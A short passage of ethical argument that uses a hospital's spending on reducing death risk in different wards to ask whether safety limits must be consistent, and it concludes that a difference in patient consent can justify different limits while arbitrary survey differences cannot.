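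This reply is right about each decision, but it doesn't show that one scale must govern all of them. A hospital could set different limits for surgery, drug trials and emergency care, each with its own reasons. These limits may be inconsistent, however. If the hospital pays $1 million to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death in one ward but won't pay $10,000 to remove the same risk in another, it could save more lives by moving the money. Whether it should depends on why the limits differ. The hospital may have a good reason to spend more on the first ward if patients there never agreed to the risk and those in the second did. If the limits differ only because different people happened to fill in each survey, it should move the money.
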